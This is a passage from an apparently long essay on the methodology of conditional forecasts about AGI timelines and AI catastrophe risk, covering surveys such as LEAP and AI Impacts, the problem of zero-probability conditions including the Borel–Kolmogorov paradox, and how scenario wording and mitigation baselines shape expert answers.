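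The Metaculus question grew out of *Forecasting thread*, a 2022 online discussion of how the risk from AI varies with when AGI arrives. One contributor's risk forecasts declined more gently, from 65% for AGI before 2025 to 45% for AGI after 2060. Multiplying each risk by the probability of its period and adding the results gave 50.45%, close to the contributor's earlier guess of about 50%. Because all the risks lie between 45% and 65%, changing only the probabilities of the arrival dates could not have moved the total outside that range.

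The contributor explained that how much the date matters depends on what it takes to make AI safe. If making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, the date hardly matters. If it takes hard technical work, a later date gives researchers more time. If it depends on governments and companies slowing down together, a later date probably helps a little, though the companies leading by then might care less about safety.

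Public statements about AI risk often leave out this information. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several from researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, though the statement Klainerman cites gives no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. This evidence does not show that Williams is the more pessimistic of the two. For illustration, if someone with his conditional forecast gave regulation or a slowdown a 50% chance, and put the risk in that case at 10%, their overall figure would be 40%.

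### AGI dates "if no catastrophe comes first"

Some conditions make early dates more likely without mentioning a date. People who discuss AI timelines sometimes ask when AGI will arrive, given that civilisation doesn't collapse for some other reason first. In *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, Scott Garrabrant (2018) objects that this is rarely the question anyone wants to ask.

His example is a forecaster called Alice. If nuclear war were impossible, she would think AGI equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. If AGI were impossible, she would think the same about a nuclear war that causes extinction. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other.

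Let x be the fraction of the century that has passed when AGI is due. AGI comes first only if the war is due later, which has probability 1 − x. An early AGI date is therefore more likely to meet the condition than a late one. AGI comes first half the time overall, so the density of its date, given that it comes first, is

(1 − x) / ½ = 2(1 − x)

and adding this up from 0 to x gives

P(AGI by x | AGI first) = 2x − x² = 1 − (1 − x)²

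AGI dates in the first decade now have a probability of 19%, and dates in the last decade have 1%. Setting the expression equal to ½ gives a median of x = 1 − √½, or about 0.29. The mean is the integral of x × 2(1 − x) from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. Alice's conditional median is therefore about 29 years and her conditional mean about 33. Garrabrant gives 33 years as the median, but it is the mean. The error doesn't affect his argument, because both figures are far below the 50 years Alice would give if she ignored war.

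Alice's unconditional median is the end of the century, because the probability that AGI arrives at all is one half, and so her probability of AGI by x is half the conditional one. The danger of war makes her conditional median 21 years earlier and her unconditional median 50 years later. Someone who heard only the conditional median of 29 years might suppose that Alice expects AGI soon.

Garrabrant suspects that most people who hear the question imagine a world where other catastrophes have been magically removed, and answer 50. He prefers that reading because it lets people compare their views about AI without comparing their views about war. But some people will apply the condition literally and answer 29, so a survey could collect both answers from respondents who all agree with Alice. One commenter thinks most people already answer the way Garrabrant wants and doubts that rewording the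 question would change survey answers much, but neither the commenter nor Garrabrant offers data.

To get the 50 without magic, Garrabrant proposes a sampling procedure:

1. Draw a future at random from the forecaster's base distribution. If it ends with AGI, record the date.
2. If it ends with a war or another catastrophe instead, note when that happens. Draw again, but only from futures in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened by that time.
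3. Repeat step 2 until a future ends with AGI, and use the recorded dates as the new distribution.

Ordinary conditioning also replaces a future that ends in war, but the replacement can be any future that meets the condition. If the war came in year 60, the replacement might have AGI in year 10. Garrabrant's procedure keeps the 60 years without AGI and replaces only what follows. A commenter points out that this gives Alice a median of 50 years. At any moment when neither event has happened, her chance of AGI in the next year depends only on how much of the century is left, and the procedure preserves that chance while removing the wars that would come before AGI.

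The same commenter objects that the procedure has no clear meaning when AGI and war share causes, such as the pace of technology or political events. Suppose Alice instead considers four equally likely futures. Two are tense. War breaks out in year 10 in one, and an arms race produces AGI in year 20 in the other. The remaining two are calm, with AGI in year 60. The procedure replaces the war with one of the three AGI futures at random, so AGI in year 20 has a probability of one third. That probability would be one half if Alice removed the war but kept the tension, and zero if she removed the tension too.

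The figure of one third doesn't describe either world without war, because the procedure replaces a tense future with a calm one two times out of three. The commenter would rather ask Alice what she would predict if her model left out the other dangers. That is a better question, but the organiser still has to specify whether the causes of war disappear along with the war, which is again the difference between the indicative and causal readings.

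Another comment describes a problem with forecasts that assume no "catastrophe" occurs. Suppose you expect people to land on another planet in 50 years, unless a disaster delays them. The more severe the disaster you imagine, the later your expected date, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The condition then excludes every future that contains it, so your expected date jumps earlier.

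Large surveys have used a condition of this kind for more than a decade. In a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked for dates on the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". The research group AI Impacts uses the same phrase in its surveys of AI researchers. In its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), 2,778 respondents answered questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who think a war over computer chips might delay research by ten years have to decide for themselves whether that is "major".

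The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance of all occupations being fully automatable until 2116. Those milestones should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they note that only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume undisrupted science. That assumption probably explains little of the gap. Alice's conditional and unconditional medians differ by a similar amount, about 71 years, but she gives extinction by nuclear war a 50% chance this century. Question format can also shift forecasts by many years. Respondents who named the year when HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

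The gap has shrunk to 56 years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article on the survey's next round, gives the dates from December 2024 as 2042 and 2098.

### The median year in LEAP

In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the median year of 2050 for AGI also depended on a condition that selects on time, namely that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Without this condition, a forecaster who thinks AGI may never come can't give a sensible average date, but the condition also removes all the late dates. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the worst misreading by also asking how likely the condition was. The last column of the table uses the median expert's answer, 80%, to remove the condition.

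| By the year | If most panelists agree before 2100 | Unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% halfway through, so the implied unconditional median is about 2057. The median superforecaster also gave the condition an 80% probability and named 2047 as the median year, so the superforecasters' implied unconditional median must be later than 2047 too.

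The size of the shift depends on the probability of the condition. Experts with the same conditional dates would all have a conditional median of 2050, but their unconditional medians could differ widely. An expert who gave the condition a 95% probability would have an unconditional median between 2051 and 2052. At 60%, the median would fall some time after 2065, and at 45% it would not fall within this century.

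The 2057 figure could be far off because it combines medians that may come from different people. Suppose three experts give the condition probabilities of 95%, 80% and 40%, with conditional medians of 2050, 2070 and 2040. The panel's medians are then 80% and 2050, as in LEAP. But the experts' unconditional medians are shortly after 2050, after 2070, and not before 2100, so the middle one is after 2070 instead of 2057. Combining each expert's two answers before taking the panel's median would avoid the problem.

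LEAP's condition also selects between routes, because the panelists have to be alive to agree. Read literally, it excludes any future in which an AI system or a war kills everyone before the panel can vote. Few respondents will have thought of this, and the effect on the year is probably small. This exclusion would matter more if someone used the same condition to ask about catastrophe, because the answer would leave out the fastest catastrophes.

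### "At some point"

The AI Impacts surveys include a question about HLMI's effects whose condition barely restricts when HLMI arrives. The question begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then say how good or bad they expect its overall long-run impact on humanity to be by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire contained almost the same assumption. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the wording used in both 2016 and 2019, so the answers are easy to compare over time.

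In 2023 the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, and the mean was 9%. To produce a figure, each respondent had to decide which arrival dates to consider and how heavily to weight them. The range of dates was wide, since the combined forecast that year gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving after 2047. Respondents also had to decide who would build HLMI, under what rules, and whether anyone would have solved the main safety problems by then. A catastrophe caused by weaker AI before HLMI existed would not count unless HLMI came later anyway.

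Most of this would be harmless if the risk were the same for every date and route, but the Metaculus forecasts suggest that many people think it is higher for early dates. If the AI researchers thought so too, their answers to the undated question should have risen as they came to expect HLMI sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, their date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Perhaps the researchers don't think early arrival is more dangerous, or perhaps they do but became less worried about HLMI at any given date. Answers to the undated question can't show which explanation is right, and the 2022 figures also come from a much smaller sample.

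An undated condition has the advantage that few people consider it improbable. If someone is nearly certain that HLMI will exist eventually, then by the total probability check her P(Y|C) will be almost the same as P(Y), her ordinary forecast. The results of the 2023 survey fit this. On its questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment that did not assume HLMI, the median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

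The AI Impacts (2022) questions about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of technology driven by AI, also tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. The median respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance 30 years after. Because the questions count from HLMI's arrival, respondents know how long the outcome has to happen, which "in the long run" does not specify. They must still decide whether to imagine HLMI arriving in 2030 or in 2090, when factories, power supplies and laws may be very different.

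AI Impacts could fix much of this with little effort. In its 2023 survey, 1,714 people gave usable dates for HLMI and 2,704 answered the question about its impact. Asking the impact question separately for HLMI arriving before 2035, between 2035 and 2060, and after 2060 would show whether respondents think the date matters. Comparing the existing answers of people who expect HLMI early with those of people who expect it late is a poor substitute, because the two groups may also disagree about how dangerous HLMI would be in any given year.

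## Conditions with zero or very small probability

When an organiser divides a condition by route and period, some of the resulting conditions may have probabilities below 1%. The ratio formula then divides by a very small number, which magnifies any error in P(Y and C), and the ratio is undefined when P(C) is exactly zero. Forecasters seldom meet an exact zero, but the arguments about that case show what someone can know about a conditional probability without a usable P(C).

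### Answers without a ratio

Many textbooks define conditional probability by the ratio formula. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) objects that people judged things likely or unlikely "given" something else long before anyone wrote down the formula. The formula is therefore a theory of a familiar idea, and it could be wrong. He looks for cases in which the conditional probability is clear but the ratio is unavailable.

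Suppose we choose a point at random on a perfectly spherical Earth, with equal areas equally likely. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere seems to be 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the probability of landing on it is zero, and the usual formula for the conditional probability, P(western hemisphere and equator) / P(equator), gives 0/0.

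Zeros of this kind are hard to avoid. At most two mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can each have 1/3 or more, and so on, so every possibility with an ordinary positive probability can be put in a numbered list, possibly an infinite one. The exact instants at which AGI might arrive are too numerous for any such list, so almost all of them must have a probability that is zero, infinitely small, vague or missing. Hájek proves a general version of this result and argues that each of the four cases is a problem for the ratio formula.

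The cases where the condition's probability is vague or missing matter most to forecasters. Someone may be unable to settle on a single probability that the Democrats will win the next election, yet give exactly 1/2 to an unrelated coin landing heads if the Democrats win. Or suppose Hájek holds up a coin that she believes is fair. Her probability of heads, given that he tosses it fairly, is 1/2. He has not said whether he will toss it, and she may have no probability for that.

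One objection is that she should give the toss a probability of 1/2, since she has no reason to favour either answer. Hájek replies that by the same reasoning she should give 1/2 to his tossing the coin while whistling "Waltzing Matilda", and 1/2 to his tossing it while singing "The Star-Spangled Banner". Another objection is that we can know a ratio without knowing its terms, as when two children balance on a seesaw and must weigh the same. But the children have weights even if we don't know them, whereas she has no probability for the toss if she has never formed one.

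The forecaster in the first section's example had probabilities for AGI and for catastrophe but no view of how they were related, so her conditional forecast was not determinate. In the coin example, the forecaster knows how the toss and the result are related, so her conditional probability is fixed even though P(C) is missing. A respondent who can't say how likely a condition is may therefore still have a good answer to the conditional question. Similarly, Hájek says that a person weighing up an act needs the probabilities of its results but doesn't have to predict whether she will do it.

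### Starting from the conditional

Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic and defining ordinary probability from it. P(Y) then becomes the probability of Y given something trivially true. Karl Popper published axioms for such a system in 1955. One of them is the product rule:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

When P(B|C) is above zero, dividing by it gives back the ratio formula. When it is zero, both sides are zero whatever the value of P(A | B and C), so the forecaster has to supply that value separately. Alfréd Rényi's system, from the same year, explicitly lists the conditions that one may use. Bruno de Finetti thought that every evaluation of probability is conditional, if only on the information the person has at the time. Easwaran answers in *Conditional Probabilities* that a person's information is a background to all her probabilities, and differs from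 a condition she might suppose. Fitelson and Hájek (2017) recommend a Popperian theory and think that adopting it would mean rethinking much of what people believe about probabilistic independence.

The main reply in defence of the ratio is that the "obvious" answers are less secure than they look. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, starts with a number X that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Given that X is either 1/4 or 3/4, most people would give each a probability of 1/2. The same condition means that the square root of X is either 1/2 or about 0.87. The square root has a probability density of 2y at any point y, so its density is about 1.7 times as high at 0.87 as at 1/2. That suggests a probability of 37% for X = 1/4 instead of 50%, although the question is the same.

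We could avoid the contradiction by treating any two exact values as equally probable. But then, even for a quantity that almost always falls very close to 1/2, 9/10 would be as probable as 1/2 once we knew the quantity was one of the two. Myrvold concludes that the probability of 1/2 for each value comes from a symmetry we choose to impose, and that it is usually better to leave such probabilities undefined.

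His reply covers exact zeros but does not address the coin example. For vague and missing probabilities, Easwaran suggests representing the forecaster by a set of precise distributions. These assign different probabilities to the toss, but the ratio is 1/2 in all of them. Hájek answers that this adds something to the ratio formula, and that we chose the set partly by consulting the forecaster's conditional judgements. He seems right about the order of explanation. The dispute matters less for forecasting, because Hájek accepts that whenever P(Y and C) and P(C) are both precise and P(C) is above zero, the conditional probability must equal their ratio.

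### Two laboratories, one moment

Suppose two laboratories will each reach AGI within the next ten years. Their dates, a and b, are independent, and each is equally likely to fall at any point in the decade. If both reach AGI at the same moment, when should we expect it to happen?

The condition a = b has probability zero, so we might approach it through conditions that have a positive probability. One way is to require the difference between the dates to be less than some tiny amount ε, and then let ε shrink. For any given a, the other date must fall in an interval of width 2ε. The width is the same in year 2 as in year 9 (ignoring the very ends of the decade), so every date remains equally likely, with density 1/10:

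expected date = ∫ a × (1/10) da from 0 to 10 = 5 years

Another way is to require the ratio b/a to lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Now b must fall between a(1 − ε) and a(1 + ε), an interval of width 2εa. This interval is nine times as wide in year 9 as in year 1, so late dates meet the condition more often. The density is proportional to a, and it must add up to 1 over the decade, which makes it a/50:

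expected date = ∫ a × (a/50) da from 0 to 10 = 1000/150 ≈ 6.7 years

In both cases the condition shrinks to a = b, but the probability that the shared date falls in the first five years is 50% by the first calculation and 25% by the second. Other approaches give other answers. For example, if we count the years from each date to the end of the decade and let the ratio of the two counts tend to 1, the expected date is 3.3 years into the decade.

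This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, named after Émile Borel and Andrey Kolmogorov, who discussed it for a sphere. Half the length of any meridian, but about 71% of the Earth's surface, is closer to the equator than to a pole. If a random point lies on the Greenwich meridian, the probability that it is closer to the equator is 50% if we treat the meridian as a circle like any other, or 71% if we treat it as one of a family of meridians that meet at the poles.

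Kolmogorov answered that a hypothesis of probability zero, taken in isolation, is "inadmissible" as a condition. It has to come from a family of alternatives, exactly one of which is true, and the conditional answers across the family must average out to the unconditional one. Overall, the later of the two laboratories has an expected date of 6.7 years. In the family of gaps, its expected date is 5 years plus half a year for each year of gap, and weighting these answers by the probability of each gap gives 6.7. In the family of ratios, its expected date is 6.7 years for every ratio, so the average is also 6.7. Simultaneous arrival belongs to both families, so its expected date is correctly given as 5 years in the family of gaps and 6.7 years in the family of ratios.

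Even specifying a family does not fully determine the answer for a single gap, because changing one answer out of infinitely many would not change the average. So the 5 and the 6.7 also depend on assuming that the answers change smoothly from one member of the family to the next.

Some statisticians find this unacceptable, because a person who learns that two quantities are equal must be able to respond to that fact alone. Easwaran replies that evidence always comes from some set of alternatives, and that ignoring them causes mistakes even when nothing has probability zero. Suppose two of three prisoners will be executed, and one of them asks a guard to name one of the other two who will die. If the guard has no preference between names when both others will die, the prisoner's chance of survival is still 1/3 after he hears a name, because the guard could have named someone whether or not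 he was going to die. A prisoner who ignores this will mistakenly think his chance has risen to 1/2.

A question with a time window avoids the paradox. The condition "within a month of each other" has a probability of about 1.7%, so the ratio formula applies and gives an expected date of 5 years. An organiser could instead require the later date to be at most 1% further away than the earlier one. That condition has a probability of about 1% and an expected date of about 6.7 years, but it includes different futures, so the two answers need not match. Myrvold points out that even an observer with unlimited powers of discrimination could record only finitely many different results in a finite notebook. Real evidence about "the same moment" therefore always has a window, and a question writer only has to state it.

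### Thin conditions

Conditions with very small but positive probabilities are a more common problem. Suppose a forecaster gives C a probability of 0.001 and puts P(Y and C) at 0.0005, give or take 0.0002. Her forecast of Y given C could then be anywhere from 30% (0.0003/0.001) to 70% (0.0007/0.001). If P(C) were 0.4 and P(Y and C) were 0.2, the same error of 0.0002 would change the conditional forecast by only 0.05 percentage points. Dividing by P(C) multiplies the error by 1/P(C), which is 1,000 in the first example.

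Rounding can badly distort a conditional probability when the condition is very unlikely. If the condition has a probability of 0.1%, and the condition and outcome together have a probability of 0.05%, the conditional probability is 50%. But a respondent who reports probabilities to the nearest tenth of a percentage point has to enter the joint probability as either 0% or 0.1%, which makes the conditional probability 0% or 100%. Estimates from computer models are also imprecise when few simulations meet the condition. If a model generates 10,000 possible futures, about 10 will meet this condition, and the share of those 10 that contain the outcome will have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Reducing that error to 2 points would take about 625,000 futures.

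Judging P(Y|C) directly can give a much steadier estimate. Consider an earthquake that destroys most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips next year. A forecaster may have little idea whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, but she can be confident that chip prices would rise. As with Hájek's coin, she reasons from the condition to the outcome without dividing one probability by another. Her uncertainty about P(C) carries over proportionally to P(Y and C), so it cancels in the ratio. If P(C) could be anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.0014 and Y follows half the time, then P(Y and C) ranges from 0.0003 to 0.0007, as in the first example, while P(Y|C) stays at 50%.

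The advantage disappears when the condition would be a sign that the forecaster's picture of the world is wrong. Suppose the two laboratories reach AGI within a day of each other. If their dates are independent, the probability of this is about 0.055%. But suppose she also thinks there is a 1% chance that the laboratories are linked, perhaps because one will announce its system as soon as the other does, and that linked laboratories would always finish within a day of each other. Then the laboratories are linked in about 95% of the futures that meet the condition. If she put the chance of a link at 0.1% instead, they would be linked in about 65% of those futures. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and most forecasters would not have thought about a link at all. A forecaster who imagines only two independent projects therefore leaves out most of the futures that meet the condition.

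People also tend to confuse P(Y|C) with P(C|Y), and this causes larger errors when C is very unlikely. If the outcome has an overall probability of 8% and the other numbers are as above, P(Y|C) is 50% but P(C|Y) is 0.0005/0.08, or about 0.6%. The total probability check does little to reveal such errors. When P(C) is 0.001, changing P(Y|C) from 0% to 100% raises P(Y) by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than most people's uncertainty about P(Y).

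### When the respondent gives the condition 0%

A respondent may give a condition a probability of 0% and then give the outcome a probability of 40% if the condition occurs. Usually she has rounded a very small probability down to zero. On a scale that also offers "1 in 1,000", "1 in 10,000" and "less than 1 in 1,000,000", she would choose one of those, and her 40% may be as good as any other judgement about a very unlikely condition.

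If she means that she has ruled the condition out, the 40% is harder to interpret. Hájek thinks some conditional probabilities still have values in such cases. Someone who has seen a die land on an odd number gives an even number zero probability, but the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is still 1. Easwaran doubts that these conditional probabilities have a clear meaning or any use, since people don't need to plan for evidence they have completely excluded.

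She can revise her beliefs by first giving up whatever made her exclude the condition, then supposing that it is true. In *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, Makinson uses the logic of such revisions to explain why it can be useful to go beyond the ratio rule. But after such a revision, the 40% comes from a different base distribution, and two people who have both ruled out AGI by 2030 may give up different beliefs to imagine it. Easwaran shows that Popper's axioms don't solve this. If the condition must include everything someone has learned, and she learns A and later learns that A is false, the condition becomes a contradiction. Every statement then has a probability of 1, including both Y and not Y.

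The organiser should therefore record this 40% separately from answers based on a positive P(C) and note what the respondent had to change. The total probability check can't detect a bad answer when P(C) is zero, because P(Y) then equals P(Y|not C) and any value of P(Y|C) passes.

A condition may already be true or false without a forecaster knowing which. For example, a laboratory may already have an unreleased system that meets the definition of AGI. On the view of chance that Hájek takes from David Lewis, the chance of a past event is 0 or 1, but an outsider's credence can lie anywhere in between, and her conditional forecast works in the usual way. An insider, however, may know that no such system exists. He can then say only what would have followed if there had been one, which is not the question the outsiders are answering. An organiser who finds out that a condition has failed should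 withdraw the question or openly rewrite it as one about what would have happened.

Some conditions are impossible because of careless drafting, such as "AGI arrives in 2035, and no system outperforms people at office work before 2040" when the definition of AGI includes office work. Answers to such a question carry no information, so the organiser should delete it. Conditions about unsolved mathematical problems can be useful even if they are impossible. A conjecture must be either true or false, but until someone finds a proof, a mathematician can reasonably give both possibilities a positive credence and say what she would expect in either case.

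### Tests and remedies

An organiser can detect most of these problems by asking for P(C) first, on a scale that allows small numbers. Respondents who have ruled the condition out can then skip the conditional question or explain what they would have to revise. Those who give it a small probability should also say how it would most likely come true, which may help them notice something like the link between the laboratories. Those who can't give a probability should still answer if they can explain how the condition would lead to the outcome.

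The organiser can also ask the respondent whether her conditional answer would change if she came to think the condition ten times as likely. It would not change for the coin or the earthquake. For the laboratories, it would depend on why she had changed her mind, because a new reason to expect a link would alter her answer, while a general increase in the speed of research might not. If she says it depends why, the organiser should probably ask about the routes separately or use a less demanding condition.

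Widening the condition is often the simplest remedy. The table keeps the 1% chance of a link and changes only the window.

| The laboratories finish within | Probability if independent | Share of qualifying futures with a link |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 0.055% | 95% |
| A month | 1.7% | 38% |
| A year | 19% | 5% |

With a window of a year, a forecaster who has overlooked the link will be only slightly wrong. But a window that long also changes the question, because someone who wants to know what happens when neither laboratory has time to react to the other learns little from laboratories that finish eleven months apart.

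How broad the condition must be depends on how accurately people can judge P(Y and C). If their judgments are accurate to within 0.2 percentage points, and the organiser wants the calculated conditional probability to be accurate to within 5 percentage points, then P(C) must be at least 0.002/0.05, or 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute has used a stricter minimum of 10% for indicator events, which are possible early signs of a later outcome.

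If the condition has to remain improbable, the organiser should ask for a range as well as a best estimate. A respondent who reasons as she would about the coin might give 48% to 52%, while one who is dividing two tiny numbers might give 30% to 70%. Without the ranges, both answers would appear in the results as 50%. The range should reflect the different routes the respondent considers plausible as well as her doubts about the arithmetic. If a respondent's range widens after she thinks of the link between the laboratories, the organiser should keep the wider one.

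## Conditions about AI that leave the base distribution open

A conditional forecast can be undetermined even when its condition has a probability of 20% or 50%, which is high enough to divide by without trouble. Usually the condition's wording covers several kinds of future, and the forecaster has never considered how likely each is relative to the others. She may know her forecast for each kind, but she can't average them without those relative probabilities.

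### Which futures count as "rapid progress"

In 2025 the LEAP survey described three scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow scenario, it is a useful assistant. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

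The experts had not given that probability, because the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match in December 2030. Critics objected in November 2025 that the best match may still be a poor one, so a vote for the rapid scenario doesn't mean that AI can do everything in the description. They also objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win. The institute accepted both points and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

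Two forecasters could both enter 23% while expecting different votes. One is sure that 23% of the panel will vote for the rapid scenario. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone votes for it and a 77% chance that nobody does. The probability that most panelists choose the rapid scenario is zero for the first forecaster and 23% for the second. If both answers are expected shares, the forecasters agree only that a panelist picked at random has a 23% chance of choosing it.

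The "best match" wording causes more trouble when the scenario becomes the condition of another question, as similar scenarios do in the economists' survey. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four capabilities a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and treats them as independent. The chance that all four arrive is then 2.6%, and the chance that at least three arrive is 17.9%. If the rapid scenario is the best match whenever at least three arrive, one capability is missing in six out of seven cases that meet the condition. Capabilities probably arrive together more often than independence implies, which would make that share smaller. Growth in 2030 might be much the same without the cancer cures but quite different without the software engineers, so a growth forecast depends on which capability is missing.

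The slow scenario has no lower limit. Its description includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and one critic thought the capabilities it describes were very unlikely by 2030. A panelist who sees no such robots in 2030 will still have to choose the slow scenario, because it is the lowest option. A forecast conditional on "slow progress" therefore covers both the world described and a world where AI has stalled.

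An organiser can test a scenario by describing a future that fits half of it and asking respondents whether that future counts as the scenario. If respondents disagree, she can report only a forecast for the closest match among three descriptions, and she should print the descriptions next to it. A more exact forecast needs a condition with one measurable capability, or a counting rule such as "at least three of these four".

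### The missing baseline

Policymakers often want to know how large a risk would be if nobody did anything about it. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's (2024) essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that this question has no answer for AI. The comment starts with asteroids. If people found a large asteroid on course for the Earth, they would try to deflect it, so a forecast that includes human action gives a lower risk. But if a government did nothing because of that lower figure, the risk would rise again, so a government deciding on asteroid defences needs to know the risk without human action.

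Without human action there would be no AI, and so no risk from it. Forecasters seem to avoid this result by imagining that AI becomes more capable while safety work stands still. The commenter considers that assumption hopelessly unrealistic, because companies make their systems more controllable and reliable as part of ordinary product development. The commenter concludes that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless.

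Climate change also results from human activity, but the commenter thinks its baseline is reasonably clear. A company with no incentive to cut its carbon dioxide emissions has no reason to care about them, so "no mitigation" describes a recognisable world. Climate scientists also make the baseline less important by writing down several emissions pathways, which list the greenhouse gases released over time, and computing the warming for each. The list stands in for everything governments and companies might do, so two teams that disagree about politics can run the same pathway without saying how probable it is. A pathway for AI would have to specify what developers spend on safety, which tests are compulsory and who can use the most capable models, and nobody has a physical model that can calculate risk from such a list.

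The comment's conclusion is too strong. An unconditional forecast needs no baseline because it already averages over whatever people will do. A causal question about a particular law doesn't need one either, because it compares the future with that law to the future without it. But the argument does show that "the risk without mitigation" has no definite value until someone specifies which safety work would stop.

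*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 272 experts that was meant to supply a baseline. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, under each of two scenarios. Under "Business as Usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under "Pragmatic Mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The top level, catastrophic harm, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as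 the collapse of democracy worldwide.

| Risk | Catastrophic harm, Business as Usual | Catastrophic harm, Pragmatic Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

This answers part of the objection. AI development continues in the first scenario, so the risk doesn't fall to zero, and the baseline has a date, since "existing practices" means those of late 2025. But AI developers' existing practices include building new safeguards for new models. Under this definition, an expert could count next year's safeguards as either business as usual or additional mitigation.

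The second scenario is deliberately vaguer. Saeri and colleagues feared that a stated budget, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning they couldn't judge. They also thought that a detailed package would build in policy assumptions that experts might reasonably reject. The six people who tested the survey took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures. Even so, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts "may have imagined different policy packages".

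Each expert rated the same risks under both scenarios, and average severity fell for all 24 risks. This supports the claim that the experts expected whatever measures they had in mind to reduce the harm, but it can't show that any particular package of measures would cut the first risk in the table by nine or ten points. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the largest risks may have fallen furthest partly because they had the most room to fall.

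One of the experts noticed that the outcome needed a baseline too, because "harm" could mean all the harm done with AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The expert's example was a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The formula might account for dozens or hundreds of deaths a year. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance might not cover, some of them would have missed out on a transplant anyway. A question about harm "from AI" should name the alternative or ask for the total number of deaths, whatever their cause.

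### Capabilities without a response

The condition "Suppose that by 2028 an AI system can find serious flaws in most widely used software" specifies what AI can do but not how people respond. The online essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) imagines a similar discovery. Some people raise their estimate of the risk because they take the discovery as evidence that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it. Others lower theirs because they expect it to frighten governments into regulating AI before AGI arrives.

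The mixture formula for routes applies here, with responses in place of routes. But a response comes after the condition is true, so specifying the route doesn't determine the response. Two experts might agree with the table that weapons and cyberattacks carry a 21% risk with business as usual and a 12% risk with pragmatic mitigation. If asked for the risk without any mention of mitigation, they could still give answers nine points apart because each assumed a different response. The experts who gave the table's estimates also rated governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI as the most responsible for dealing with nearly all the risks. A question that mentions only capabilities doesn't specify what those organisations do.

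Some respondents will assume that today's policies continue, which adds a second condition that the organiser never stated. Neither reading of "if" supports this assumption. On the indicative reading, news of the capability is also evidence about how governments are likely to react. On the causal reading, the capability is introduced from outside, but its consequences still follow, including any new laws.

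A published forecast can also change the response. Suppose the risk is 20% if governments do nothing and 10% if they restrict access to the system. A forecast of 20% might lead them to restrict access, which would make the forecast too high, while a forecast of 10% might lead them to do nothing, which would make it too low. Forecasts conditional on a stated response avoid this problem, because the risk given restricted access is the same whether or not the forecast leads anyone to restrict access.

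The organiser can check whether a forecaster has considered how governments or developers would respond to the condition by asking her to describe the year after it came true. If she mentions neither, or says that her answer depends on them, the organiser should ask for separate forecasts under two or three stated responses. The organiser can combine these into one number only if the forecaster also has a probability for each response.

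### Does the probability depend on the framework?

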